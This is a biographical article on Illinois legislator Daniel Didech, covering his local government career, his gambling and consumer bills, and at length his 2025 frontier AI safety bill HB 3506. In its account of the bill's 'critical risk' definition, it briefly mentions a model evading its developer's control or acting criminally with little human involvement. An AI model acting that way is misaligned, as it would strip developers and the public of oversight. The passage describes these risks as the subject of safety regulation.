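# Daniel Didech: Illinois state representative and sponsor of frontier AI safety laws

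## From Vernon Township to the Illinois House, 2017 to 2019

Daniel Didech is a Democratic lawyer from Buffalo Grove, a suburb north of Chicago, who has served in the Illinois House of Representatives since January 2019. Few of his bills drew much notice outside the state until 2026, when he was the House sponsor of SB 315, the first US state law to require annual outside audits of the largest AI developers.

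That law is about frontier models, the most powerful AI models at any given time. A developer makes one by running an enormous amount of text and other data through a program that adjusts itself as it goes. This takes so much computing power that only a few companies can pay for it. A single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. This range of abilities worries legislators, because a model that can help a laboratory with biology might also help someone make a weapon, and one that finds security flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for a thief. Some also fear that a model will act against its developer's wishes, since developers cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do. Without a law, each company decides for itself how hard to look for these dangers and how much to tell the public.

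Didech's background is in local government law. According to his official biography, the Illinois General Assembly's *Daniel Didech (D)*, he is a lifelong resident of Buffalo Grove who graduated from Stevenson High School and worked on behalf of children with special needs at Jewish Child & Family Services, a social service agency. Vote Smart, a nonprofit that tracks candidates, dates his history degree from Roosevelt University to 2010 and his law degree from Valparaiso University to 2014. It also lists a job in 2013 at the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for the US Congress, and one in 2015, before he ran for the legislature, as assistant legal counsel to the president of the Illinois Senate. Later in 2015 he was an associate at the Del Galdo Law Group, and he worked as a municipal attorney, representing villages, school districts, park districts and community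 colleges.

### Supervisor of Vernon Township

An Illinois township is a layer of government below the county that overlaps with villages and cities. Vernon Township, in Lake County, covers all or part of eleven municipalities, including Buffalo Grove, plus some unincorporated land. It assesses property for taxation, maintains roads in the unincorporated parts and runs services such as a food pantry. The supervisor is its chief executive and sits on its five-member board. But voters elect the assessor separately, and until 2021 they also elected a highway commissioner, so the supervisor could not give orders to either official. Both of Didech's big fights as supervisor arose from that arrangement.

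He ran in April 2017 on a Democratic slate. In *Daniel Didech*, a questionnaire the Daily Herald published during the campaign, he complained that the board had raised the property tax levy (the total it sets out to collect) four years in a row and had approved automatic annual raises for all eight elected officials. He promised to give his own raises to the food pantry, expand rides for seniors, and post the township's bills online at least 72 hours before the board approved them. He also promised to work closely with the highway commissioner and with the assessor, Gary Raupp. He strongly supported Raupp's lawsuit against Lake County officials over property assessments, which determine each owner's share of the levy.

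Didech's slate won. Within months the township assessor, Gary Raupp, who had run on the rival Republican-backed slate, sued Didech and the township board. The board had met to discuss accusations that two employees in the assessor's office were creating a hostile work environment for women there. According to the Daily Herald's *Vernon Township assessor sues board, supervisor over meeting*, Raupp alleged that the board had not given the 48 hours' public notice that the state's Open Meetings Act requires, and that neither the board nor Didech, as supervisor, had authority over his staff. Didech answered that the meeting was an emergency session, exempt from the notice rule, because Raupp had not acted on the complaints. He said its purpose was "to persuade Gary Raupp to do the right thing." Raupp's lawyer called it political retribution.

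That purpose looks like an awkward fit for an emergency exemption, however serious the complaints were. In its *Endorsement* for the 2018 Democratic primary, the Daily Herald's editorial board credited Didech with acting quickly but called his handling of the case "a bit ham-handed." The definition of an emergency apparently remained unsettled in state law, or at least Didech thought so, because one of the bills he filed for the 2025 session has the short title "OPN MTG-EMERGENCY DEFINED" in the Illinois General Assembly listing.

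Didech's main claim on taxes is that he cut the township's levy by more than five percent in his first year while expanding services. His website attributes the cut to new sources of revenue and lower administrative costs. The Daily Herald's *District 59 Democratic candidates discuss property taxes, other issues* included the figure in March 2018 and attributed it to him. The newspaper's *Vernon Township supervisor stepping down in spring* reported that his successor, Jon Altenberg, said the levy fell from $3.68 million to $3.06 million, or about 17 percent, during Altenberg's time as supervisor. That drop came after Didech left, so it cannot confirm what happened in 2017. Five percent of a $3.68 million levy is a little under $200,000 a year.

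### The road district

The second fight, over the township's road district, is much better documented. Vernon Township's roads belonged to this district, a small separate government headed by the elected highway commissioner, with its own power to tax. It maintained about 13 miles of road, which made it the sixth smallest of the 15 township road districts in Lake County; the largest had more than 86. In August 2017 Governor Bruce Rauner signed a law that let township boards ask voters whether to abolish such districts. Vernon Township set up a study committee the next month and held three open meetings, and on February 14, 2018 the board voted 5-0 to put the question on the November ballot, according to the Daily Herald's *Vernon Township voters to decide future of road district*.

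The commissioner, Michael Lofstrom, had run on Didech's slate the year before. Abolishing the district would eliminate his job, which accounted for all the savings. The township's study put his salary and benefits at $107,750 a year and projected no cut in service. Didech acknowledged to the newspaper that officials had not decided whether to return the money to taxpayers or spend it elsewhere. He also said the township's levy would rise once it took over the roads, though probably to less than the two old levies combined.

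Didech also called the commissioner's post "very unaccountable" because nobody oversaw its spending, according to the Daily Herald's *Should Vernon Township voters eliminate highway district?*, published before the vote. Lofstrom replied that he was responsive because voters elected him, and that removing the post would be undemocratic. He added that the board had done no real financial analysis beyond his pay, and that costs would rise if the township later hired contractors. Didech denied any plan to do so. The supervisor of West Deerfield Township, which paid Vernon's road crew to maintain a couple of miles of its roads, also opposed the change and praised the crew's work.

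Lofstrom's point about elections was reasonable, and Didech had made it himself in 2017, when he defended townships on the ground that a locally elected assessor answers to voters while county officials do not. A year later he argued that a locally elected commissioner answered to nobody. The two positions are compatible if an election every four years is too weak a check on day-to-day spending and a board that meets in public is a better one. Didech seems to have thought so, since he told the newspaper that management by a five-member board would make the road service "more accessible."

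Voters agreed with him by about three to one, with an unofficial count of 17,580 to 5,909 (Zawislak, *Vernon Township road district on way out*). The change was due to take effect when Lofstrom's term ended in May 2021. It did go through, and Altenberg later listed the end of the commissioner's post, which he said had paid about $110,000 a year, among the township's achievements.

It is less clear how much the referendum mattered. State law now requires townships in Lake and McHenry counties to abolish any road district with less than 15 miles of road when the commissioner's term expires (FindLaw, *Illinois Statutes Chapter 605. Roads and Bridges § 5/6-140*). That rule was already law before May 2021. Vernon's district had 13 miles of road, so it would probably have closed on the same schedule whatever voters decided in 2018. Didech's effort came before the requirement and had the voters'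 consent.

### The 2018 race for the 59th District

By the time of the road vote, Didech was on the ballot himself. Carol Sente, the Democrat who had represented the 59th House District since 2009, announced in September 2017 that she would not run again. Until its boundaries changed in January 2023, the district covered parts of 21 communities in central Lake County and northern Cook County, including large sections of Buffalo Grove, Mundelein, Wheeling, Vernon Hills and Lincolnshire. Democrats had held it since the redistricting after the 2000 census, so the primary mattered at least as much as the general election.

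His primary opponent was Susan Malter, a Lake Forest attorney and former Cook County prosecutor who had founded a nonprofit for children of at-risk families. They agreed on abortion rights and on licensing gun dealers but differed more on taxes. Didech wanted a freeze on property taxes and larger exemptions for seniors, veterans and middle-class homeowners, and he offered his township as the model for the state. Malter also wanted relief but said the lost revenue "has to come from somewhere." She favored a progressive state income tax, although she had not settled on brackets, and wanted to stop funding schools with property taxes.

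Her answer was more complete. Didech blamed high property taxes partly on the state, which had gone through a long budget crisis and left schools and local governments short of money. A freeze alone does not address that. In the Daily Herald's *Daniel Didech*, his questionnaire for the 2018 primary, he proposed cutting wasteful programs while protecting services for vulnerable people, but this does not explain where a sum as large as the state's shortfall would come from.

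His other answers to that questionnaire were mostly typical of a suburban Democrat in 2018. He wanted to fully fund Planned Parenthood, ban military-style assault rifles and bump stocks, and stop insurers from turning people away over pre-existing conditions. He supported an independent commission to draw legislative districts and opposed any term limit that would stop voters from re-electing representatives they liked. He was cautious about recreational marijuana and wanted to hear from police, educators and doctors first. The newspaper did not ask about technology, and he did not mention it in the space left for other issues.

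The Daily Herald endorsed Malter, citing her broader civic experience. Sente and her predecessor, Kathy Ryg, endorsed Didech, who also had strong support from the party organization and raised substantially more money. He won on March 20, 2018, by 5,942 votes to 3,891, according to Ballotpedia's *Daniel Didech*.

The general election was nastier. The Republican nominee, Karen Feldman, was a real estate broker and Lincolnshire village trustee who campaigned on changing the property tax and school funding systems and wanted referendums on redistricting and term limits. She accused Didech of fearmongering in his mailings. In its *Endorsement* for the general election, the Daily Herald's editorial board complained of mailers from both campaigns that "go beyond stretching the truth," but recommended Didech for his efforts to cut costs in the township.

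Didech won on November 6 with 61 percent of the vote, receiving 22,038 votes to Feldman's 13,891. According to Ballotpedia, his 2018 campaign received $869,322 in contributions, more than his next two campaigns combined. He took office on January 9, 2019, and Altenberg, until then a township trustee, was appointed to replace him as supervisor.

### How a bill moves in Illinois

Didech joined the General Assembly, the state legislature, which has a House of 118 members and a Senate of 59. Each General Assembly lasts two years. A House member introduces a bill by filing it with the clerk and becomes its chief sponsor, who manages its passage through the chamber. The bill then goes to the Rules Committee, a small panel controlled by the majority's leaders, which decides whether to send it to a committee that handles its subject.

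Filing a bill takes little effort, and members file many. On January 9, 2025 alone, 24 of Didech's bills went to the Rules Committee, on subjects including flamethrowers, Diwali, the taxation of hearing aids and vacancies in the office of township supervisor. A bill at this stage may be a serious project or little more than a placeholder for later work.

If the subject committee approves a bill, it moves to the House floor, where members can amend it before the final vote. The bill needs 60 votes to pass, a majority of all members, including those absent. The Senate repeats the process with its own committees and needs 30 votes. A member of the second chamber becomes the bill's chief sponsor there, so a House member manages a Senate bill in the House. If the second chamber changes the text, the first has to vote again to accept the changes.

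More bills fail by missing deadlines than by losing floor votes. The leaders of each chamber set dates by which a bill must clear committee and pass the floor, and the House sends a bill that misses its date back to the Rules Committee. This re-referral usually ends a bill's progress for that session, though leaders can extend a deadline or revive the bill later in the same General Assembly. It happened to HB 1861, a 2021 bill to extend the rule on short road districts from Lake and McHenry counties to the whole state. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2021) records its re-referral on March 27 of that year and marks it "Dead." Bills still pending when a new General Assembly convenes, in January of each odd-numbered year, expire, and a sponsor who wants to try again has to file a new one.

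Members can get around the calendar with an amendment that deletes everything in a bill after its opening formula and substitutes a different text. They file some bills, called shell bills, for this purpose. A shell bill makes a trivial change, such as a technical correction to the section that names an existing act, and can be replaced when someone needs it. The state constitution requires each chamber to read a bill by title on three different days, but in practice readings of the old text count toward the new one. A proposal can therefore reach final passage within days of its first publication. Sponsors like this because negotiations tend to run until the last week of the spring session, but it leaves the public little time to read the result. A bill's number and filing date may also reveal little about its contents, so anyone following it has to check which version a vote or comment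 refers to.

The spring session normally ends on May 31. A bill that passes after that date cannot take effect before June 1 of the following year unless three-fifths of each chamber vote for it. Once both chambers agree on a text, they have 30 days to send it to the governor, who then has 60 days to sign or veto it. The governor can also return it with specific changes for the legislature to accept or reject. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of each chamber, which is 71 votes in the House and 36 in the Senate.

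## Committees, laws and party office, 2019 to 2026

Didech, a former township supervisor and municipal attorney, first sat on the Counties and Townships, Judiciary–Civil, Energy and Environment, and State Government Administration committees. He also served on four subcommittees, including one on consolidation and taxes. He later became vice chair of Energy and Environment, according to Vote Smart.

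Committee members can question the people who testify on a bill. The chair has more power, running the hearings and deciding which scheduled bills to take up and in what order. A bill the chair never calls will probably miss its deadline. A vice-chair mostly fills in when the chair is away.

In January 2023 House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch named Didech chairman of the Gaming Committee, which handles casinos, racetracks, the lottery, sports betting and video gambling machines. Didech had played poker professionally from 2006 to 2011 and had been a licensed racehorse owner, according to the Illinois House Democrats' *Didech Appointed Chairman of House Gaming Committee* (2023). He still chairs the committee in the 104th General Assembly. It has 12 Democrats and 6 Republicans, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *House Gaming Committee* page.

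The Illinois General Assembly's *House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, & IT Committee* page also lists him as vice-chair of that smaller committee, which has eight Democrats and four Republicans. Edgar González Jr., a Chicago Democrat who also sits on Gaming, chairs it. In 2023, when another member was vice-chair, the committee received bills on social media moderation, data privacy, TikTok on state property and an AI task force, according to the Illinois House Democrats' *DeLuca Named Vice Chairperson of House Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, & IT Committee* (2023). Didech's other committees in the 104th General Assembly include Judiciary–Civil, Insurance, and Revenue and Finance, and he leads subcommittees on commercial and property law and on teacher policy.

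### Merging small governments

Didech has repeatedly sponsored bills on the structure of local government, consumer protection, the rights of crime victims and, since 2023, gambling. The local government bills continued his work in Vernon Township.

In 2019 Didech was chief House sponsor of SB 90, which lets local governments dissolve a drainage district that largely overlaps with a municipality and take over the district's work. Like road districts, drainage districts levy their own taxes. Many date from when the land they drain was farmland, and where suburbs have since grown over it, residents may pay both a district and a village to deal with stormwater. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill that year, according to the Illinois House Democrats' *Rep. Daniel Didech* page.

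According to Didech's release on the bill (on the same page of his website as Cabrera's *Didech Celebrates Wins from this Legislative Session*, 2021), it would "eliminate small taxing bodies." That slightly overstates its effect, since the law only permits local governments to act and the savings depend on how many do. Didech described such measures as "small steps."

The same year, he supported a much larger merger, of 649 local police and fire pension funds into two, which the Illinois House Democrats presented as a way to hold down property taxes. Another of his bills, HB 56 of 2021, made it easier for the public to find the total pay of elected county officials. Counties had to publish what they paid these officials, but the figures often left out stipends from the state. The bill passed both chambers.

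### Consumers and victims

Didech's best-known consumer law before 2026 was probably one he sponsored on wet wipes. Many wipes do not break up in water, and they had clogged and backed up a local sewer system. The law, which Pritzker signed in August 2021, requires such wipes to carry a "Do Not Flush" label. Stores can still sell them, so the law relies on buyers to read the package.

One of his bills that year, HB 58, came from a constituent in Mundelein who had found a restrictive covenant in her deed, a clause of the kind that once barred people of a certain race or religion from a property. Such clauses have no legal force, but she had no simple way to remove hers. The bill created a procedure for filing a correction. Cabrera lists it among eight of Didech's bills that passed both chambers in spring 2021. Others banned cancellation fees on phone, internet and utility contracts when the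 customer dies, made it easier for homeowners to install solar panels, and excused students from exercise in gym class during religious fasts.

He was chief House sponsor of SB 380, which created the Illinois Fertility Fraud Act in 2023. Some fertility doctors had secretly used their own sperm to treat patients, and many families learned of it only decades later from home DNA tests. The act bars providers from using their own reproductive material without the patient's informed consent. It also lets victims sue for damages, which is important because families may have little other recourse so long after the treatment.

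Two more bills concern victims of domestic and sexual violence. HB 1278, which became law in 2025 with Didech as chief sponsor, guarantees employees access to evidence of the violence stored on an employer's phone, such as photos of injuries or threatening messages. It also forbids employers from retaliating against them for using the phone to record it. HB 4394, his bill from the following session year, allows survivors to ask for an officer of a particular sex or gender when police interview them and to have a support person in the room.

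Didech was more combative about industrial pollution. Two plants in Lake County used ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. At a 2019 rally in Gurnee, he complained that executives and lobbyists came to Springfield to deny the danger, and said it was "the same thing we heard from the tobacco companies." He voted that fall for limits on the gas.

### Gambling

His early bills as Gaming chairman were fairly modest. In February 2024 he filed the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5307* (2024), which would create a task force on problem gambling to advise the legislature on how the state should help people with a gambling disorder. That spring the arcade chain Dave & Buster's announced a partnership with Lucra to let customers compete digitally. Didech saw this as unlicensed gambling and responded with a bill to stop such businesses from promoting or facilitating wagers on their games, which more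 than 25 members cosponsored, according to Legal Sports Report's *Legislator Files Illinois Sports Betting Bill Prohibiting Wagers At Dave & Busters*. His committee then amended an older bill, HB 394, to include the proposal and sent it to the House floor, according to Legal Sports Report's *Illinois Sports Betting Bill Targeting Dave & Buster's Moves Forward*.

Taxes on sports betting became the larger dispute. Illinois legalized sports betting in 2019 and taxed sportsbooks' revenue at a flat 15 percent. In 2024 the legislature replaced this with rates of 20 to 40 percent that rise with a company's revenue. A year later it added a surcharge of 25 cents on each of a company's first 20 million online bets in a year and 50 cents on each one after that. Chicago added its own 10.25 percent tax on sportsbooks' revenue from the city in January 2026.

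Didech filed HB 4171 in October 2025 to stop Chicago from taxing sports betting. The bill would forbid local governments to tax or regulate it. In *Didech Files Bill to Block New Local Taxes on Sports Betting* (2025), his office presented the bill as a defense of consumers and of consistent statewide rules. He told the Daily Herald, in *State lawmakers move to block towns from imposing taxes on sports betting*, that the legislature had never wanted "a patchwork of different rules and different tax rates." The bill had sponsors from both parties and cleared his committee in February 2026. Chicago expected $26.2 million from the tax and had defended it as a way to balance its budget without cutting essential services or raising costs for working families. The sportsbooks' trade group had meanwhile sued the city, arguing that state law already forbade the tax.

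On February 5, 2026, Didech filed HB 5143, which would have ended the state's own surcharge on sports bets on July 1. The surcharge was unpopular with bettors and sportsbooks, but Altruda (2026) reported in *Didech Submits Bill To Repeal Illinois Sports Wagering Surcharge* that it had raised $62.2 million in six months, when the state had expected $40 million for the whole year. FanDuel and DraftKings had paid 82 percent of that $62.2 million. After eight months the total was $83.6 million, according to InGame, a rate of about $125 million a year.

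Opponents of the betting taxes, including legislators of both parties, warned that the taxes would push people toward illegal bookmakers. The figures so far only weakly support this. Illinois sportsbooks took 25 percent fewer bets in February 2026 than a year earlier, but the total amount wagered rose 1.5 percent, to $1.17 billion, so the average bet grew from about $42 to about $57. Some sportsbooks had raised their minimum bets and others had passed the surcharge on to customers, so most of the change could be people making fewer, larger bets. Some bettors may also have left for illegal sites, but the totals cannot show how many.

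The sharpest criticism of the repeal effort came from Jim Dey, a columnist for the News-Gazette in Champaign. He wrote that "friendly legislators" were trying to repeal a tax the industry disliked, and that they would get nowhere while the state's finances were so poor (Dey (2026), in *Gov. Pritzker's Wager on a Sports-Betting Tax in Illinois is Paying Off*). The column did not name Didech, but his bill sought such a repeal. Dey had a point about the budget, since Pritzker was asking for roughly $600 million in new taxes at the time. Didech's argument for uniform rules applies to Chicago's tax but does not address Dey's objection, because the surcharge is already statewide.

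HB 5143 had stalled by the time the column appeared. It had gone to the Revenue and Finance Committee, where Didech is a member but not the chair, and the House had re-referred it to the Rules Committee on March 27 (the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 5143* (2026)).

He filed a companion bill, HB 5142, on prediction markets. On these exchanges, such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, including a team winning. The state gambling regulator had ordered several of them to stop offering sports contracts in Illinois but had not sued any. HB 5142 would define taking part in any prediction market as sports wagering, whatever the operator calls it, bringing the exchanges under the state's betting law. The tax bills and the bills against unlicensed competitors would both have helped the licensed sportsbooks, at least in the short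 run.

Didech was the chief House sponsor of SB 2749, which became law in 2026. It recognizes gambling disorder under the Illinois Substance Use Disorder Act and expands treatment, prevention and public awareness programs. Illinois law had not previously treated compulsive gambling as an addiction formally, even as the state licensed more ways to gamble. An analyst at the Illinois Association for Behavioral Health told Capitol News Illinois that the bill was "probably one of the biggest gambling bills" in many years. But the law does not make treatment eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, so many people who need treatment may still be unable to pay for it. The analyst hoped another bill would build on the law in the next session.

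### Elections and party office

Didech has won re-election comfortably since 2018, and he had no opponent in the Democratic primaries of 2020, 2022 and 2024. No Republican ran against him in November 2020. He beat Charles Roeske in 2022 with 66.5 percent of the vote, 20,619 to 10,398, in a redrawn district that reached into Waukegan and Park City. In 2024 he beat Chris Henning with 63.6 percent, 26,927 to 15,421. Contributions to his campaigns fell from $448,550 in 2020 to $310,696 in 2022 and $212,777 in 2024, according to Ballotpedia, although the last figure may be incomplete.

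The seat was on the ballot again on November 3, 2026. Didech had won by 27 points two years earlier and was not among the vulnerable Democrats. Democrats swept the statewide offices and enlarged their majorities in both chambers, according to CBS News' *Illinois Democrats sweep statewide races, expand already-historic supermajorities in House and Senate* (2026). Their House majority grew from 78 seats to 84.

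By then he was also chairman of the Lake County Democratic Party. Lauren Beth Gash, who had led it since August 2020, announced in March 2026 that she would not seek another term, and she endorsed Didech. State Representative Laura Faver Dias ran alongside him for first vice chair. Precinct committeepersons, the party's neighborhood representatives, elected him chair for the 2026–2028 term. A county chair recruits candidates and helps them organize and raise money. When Didech took over, Democrats held 10 of the county's 14 legislative seats, every top countywide office and 14 of 19 county board seats, according to the Daily Herald's *'We've built a tremendous infrastructure'* (2026).

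### Uniform laws, and technology before 2025

Didech has also been a member of the Uniform Law Commission since 2021. This national body of state-appointed lawyers drafts model statutes that legislatures can pass so that, for example, a loan or a custody order has similar effects across state lines. The commission cannot make law, so its drafts need sponsors in each state, and Didech has sponsored some in Illinois. His bills for the 2025 session included the Uniform Special Deposits Act, on money that a bank holds for a specific purpose, and a uniform act on voidable transactions, which are deals that creditors can undo because a debtor used them to put property out of reach.

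Technology was a minor subject for him until then. The 2024 arcade bill touched on it but was about gambling. By mid-January 2025, before HB 3506, he had filed 29 bills for the new General Assembly, and none of their short titles in the Illinois General Assembly listing mentions AI. The closest are HB 1278, on evidence stored on employers' devices, and a bill on automated requests under the Open Meetings Act.

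## HB 3506, the first frontier AI bill, 2025

Didech filed HB 3506, his first bill on AI safety, on February 7, 2025. It would have required companies that train the most expensive AI models to publish a plan for preventing disasters, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had. The bill never reached a vote of the full House. Didech returned to the subject the next year with SB 315.

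### Where the bill came from

Didech does not seem to have said publicly in 2025 what drew him to the subject, and no organization appears to have claimed credit for the bill.

Whoever drafted HB 3506 probably adapted SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, or something based on it, and missed a passage. The best evidence is in the introduced text, which the Illinois General Assembly published as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025). Its definition of "employee" includes contractors who deal with "the risk of critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives." Those terms come from SB 1047, and HB 3506 neither defines them nor uses them anywhere else.

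According to *The State of State AI Law*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysis by Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), California's SB 1047 was the first bill in any state or in Congress to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. HB 3506 left out SB 1047's most disputed provisions, which would have made developers liable for critical harms, required them to build in a way to shut a model down completely, and made cloud computing companies monitor their customers. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe a general shift among state legislators from liability to transparency after the veto, and Didech's bill was an early example.

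In 2026, Didech explained why he thought a state should act. He said that a federal approach would be best but that Congress had not taken up the issue, according to the law firm Akerman. In Emanuel Chris Welch's release that year, *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*, Didech said the General Assembly had an obligation to protect residents from catastrophic outcomes. He may well have thought the same in 2025, but neither statement explains how a former municipal attorney with little record on technology came to file HB 3506.

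By the spring of 2026, Didech had ties to people who work on AI safety. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, supported his next AI safety bill, HB 4705, and Daniel Ziegler, a senior manager at the AI developer Anthropic, had given $5,500 to his campaign, according to Transformer's *AI's next big blue battleground*. These ties don't show who, if anyone, brought him the 2025 bill.

### What the introduced bill required

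The bill opens with findings, where legislators explain its purpose. They say AI could benefit medicine, climate science and education, but warn that future models could help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and could cause serious harm "with limited human intervention."

Everything else depends on the term "critical risk." This is a foreseeable and non-trivial risk that a developer's foundation model, a general-purpose model that learns from broad data, will kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm has to come about by one of four routes:

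- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack
- conduct with little human involvement that would be a crime if a person did it, provided the crime requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence
- a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control

If a person uses a model to cause the harm, the harm counts only if the developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely. A poisoning would probably not count if a chatbot gave the poisoner only information available in any library book. The definition also covers storing a model, so a developer would have to consider the theft of a model it had never released.

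Each developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol covering 13 items. The most important are probably the thresholds at which the developer would consider a critical risk intolerable, its reasons for choosing them, and what it would do if a model crossed one. The protocol would also have to describe how the developer tests its models, decides whether to release a risky one, prevents intruders and its own staff from stealing its models, and would respond to an emergency.

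The bill let each developer decide what its own policy would say. A developer could set a very high threshold if it offered some justification, and the bill did not directly prohibit releasing a dangerous model. Leading developers already published similar policies voluntarily, as Phillips-Robins and Singer note. The main change would have been to make it illegal for a company to ignore its own policy.

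The developer could still change the policy. It had up to 30 days after a material change took effect to publish it, so it could loosen a rule before telling the public. The protocol had to state the conditions for making changes, which would have limited this somewhat, but the developer wrote those conditions too.

At least every 90 days, the developer would have to publish a risk assessment report with the conclusions of its recent assessments. If the risks had changed since the last report, it would have to assess whichever of its models, released or not, would be most dangerous without safeguards. If it had released a model that would be more dangerous without safeguards than any it already offered, it would have to explain why it released the model and describe the safeguards. It would also have to keep its test records for five years, in enough detail for outside experts to repeat the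 tests.

Once every calendar year, a "reputable" third-party auditor would assess whether the developer had followed its protocol and whether it had knowingly published anything false or misleading. The auditor would also list any passages too vague to check, which is useful because a company bound by its own promises has a reason to write them loosely. The developer would have to publish the audit report within 90 days of its completion. But the bill did not define "reputable" or set any standard for the auditor's independence, and the developer would choose and presumably pay the auditor.

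The bill applied the state's Whistleblower Act to employees who warned the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial critical risk. It also required developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who used it, and share the complaints every quarter with officers and directors who had no conflict of interest.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue a developer that broke its rules on protocols, reports or audits, and a court could have imposed a civil penalty of up to $1 million. That maximum was one percent of the least a company could spend on computing and still be covered, so the fine alone would have done little to deter violations. The attorney general's power to seek a court order was probably more important. It covered any violation of the act and activities that posed "an imminent threat of catastrophic harm to the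 public."

The bill gave victims no new right to sue, but it listed factors for courts to consider in ordinary negligence cases, including the quality of a developer's protocol, how its precautions compared with competitors', and whether the social benefit of its conduct outweighed the risk. A company with a weak protocol might therefore have faced more trouble from a private lawsuit after a disaster than from the state's fine.

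### Who would have to comply

Didech filed Amendment 1, a replacement text that rewrote the test for coverage, on March 18. The Illinois General Assembly published it as *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025).

The introduced bill applied to any developer that had ever trained a foundation model with at least $100 million of computing power. Amendment 1 applied to a "large developer," defined as one that had developed a model with at least $5 million of computing power and had used at least $100 million of computing power on foundation models in the preceding 12 months. Both versions valued computing power at cloud market prices, so a company could not stay below the thresholds by running its own data centers cheaply.

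If a firm trained two models within a year, one with $60 million of computing and the other with $50 million, the introduced bill would not apply because neither model reached $100 million. Amendment 1 would apply, because both models exceeded $5 million and together they cost $110 million. If another firm's only model cost $150 million three years ago, the introduced bill would apply to that firm indefinitely, even if it had stopped training models. Amendment 1 would not apply, because the firm has spent nothing on training in the past year.

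The amended test seems better overall, since under the original a company could have avoided every duty by dividing its budget among several large models. But the second firm might still be selling its $150 million model, and under Amendment 1 it would no longer have to publish reports or hire an auditor. The $5 million condition would rarely matter, because a firm would need more than 20 models, each costing less than $5 million, to spend $100 million and still fall outside the law.

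### The two amendments

Amendment 1 also removed evasion of control from the routes to a critical risk, though developers would still have to explain how their tests accounted for it. This narrowed the definition only slightly, because a model that escaped its developer's control and then built a weapon or launched a cyberattack would still fall under the other routes. The amended definition would not cover an escaped model that caused a disaster through conduct that was not one of the listed crimes, such as an ordinary accident.

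The whistleblower section grew considerably. Large developers with at least one employee in Illinois could not forbid staff from telling the government about concerns over critical risk, or punish them for raising such concerns with the authorities or their superiors. An employee who faced retaliation could sue for reinstatement, back pay, legal costs and up to $10,000 in damages, plus a $10,000 penalty payable to the employee.

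Didech filed a second replacement, Amendment 2, on April 8, which the Illinois General Assembly also published as *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025). It would have made several concessions to developers, but the House never adopted it.

| | Introduced, February 7 | Amendment 1, March 18 | Amendment 2, April 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who has ever trained a model with $100 million of computing | Large developers: one model of at least $5 million, and $100 million in total over the past 12 months | Same as Amendment 1 |
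| Critical risk | "Non-trivial" risk, four routes | "Material" risk, three routes; evading control remains only in the testing duties | Same as Amendment 1 |
| Regular public report | Every 90 days | Every 90 days | Every 180 days |
| Yearly audit report | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it | Developer keeps it for five years; attorney general may inspect it |
| Auditor's staff | No requirement | Must include experts in corporate compliance and in AI safety | Same as Amendment 1 |
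| Whistleblowers | Existing state law, plus an internal channel | Adds a ban on retaliation and a right to sue | Keeps these for employees; contractors get only a ban on contracts that silence them |
| Grounds for redaction | Developer's trade secrets, public safety, national security, other laws | Adds the auditor's trade secrets | Adds customer and employee privacy |
| Maximum civil penalty for protocol, report and audit violations | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

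The change to the reports would have caused longer delays than the table suggests. In the first two versions, each report covered a 90-day period ending 30 days before publication, so the public might wait up to 120 days for a developer to explain the release of a more dangerous model. Amendment 2 lengthened the period to 180 days and ended it 60 days before publication, which raised the longest wait to 240 days. Developers often release several models in that time.

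Keeping the audit private was the larger concession. Customers, researchers and other legislators would not have learned what the auditor found, and the attorney general would have had to ask for the report. The change also looks hurried, because the amendment still let auditors redact their reports before publication even though nobody had to publish them anymore.

### The committee vote and the opposition

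The bill went to the Cybersecurity, Data Analytics, & IT Committee, where Didech was vice-chair. On March 20 the committee adopted Amendment 1 and approved the amended bill 7 to 4. The Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2025) lists seven Democrats, including Didech, as voting for the bill, and Republicans David Friess, Norine Hammond, Paul Jacobs and Jeff Keicher as voting against it. Jaime Andrade Jr., the committee's eighth Democrat, did not vote.

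The same day, the Republicans joined a 12-0 vote for another AI bill, HB 3646, on a state AI task force (Open States, *Vote on HB 3646*, 2025). The Illinois Chamber of Commerce, which opposed Didech's bill, supported this one because the task force included industry. HB 3646 later passed the House 111-0, but the Senate committee that received it never took it up.

The tech industry and other business groups opposed HB 3506, and it advanced only after its sponsor agreed to keep working on amendments (Miller (2025), in *AI safety bill advances to Illinois House floor*). It is unclear which groups supported it.

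In its report on the 2025 session, the Illinois Chamber of Commerce called the bill "inherently problematic from a compliance perspective" and said it raised many trade secret concerns. The compliance objection is hard to assess because the Chamber did not elaborate. A company that spends $100 million a year on computing should be able to afford an audit and four reports. Companies had better reason to worry about vague terms such as "non-trivial" risk, and about having to satisfy many states with different rules.

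The bill already partly protected trade secrets. Developers could redact them from anything they published, as long as they described and justified the redaction, kept the full document for five years and let the attorney general see it on request. But the auditor would have access to all the documents the bill required and to anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. The bill did not require the auditor to keep this material confidential, though a developer could have done so in the contract.

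Didech does not appear to have answered these objections in public. Amendment 2 was probably his reply, since it came 19 days after he promised the committee further changes, and most of what it added would have suited the opponents.

Amendment 2 came too late for the bill to advance. The House had given the bill its second reading on March 26 and held it at that stage, where members can still amend it. Didech filed the amendment on April 8, and it went to the committee that day. On April 11, the House re-referred the bill and the amendment to the Rules Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* (2025). Representative Matt Hanson became a cosponsor in January 2026, but the bill did not move again.

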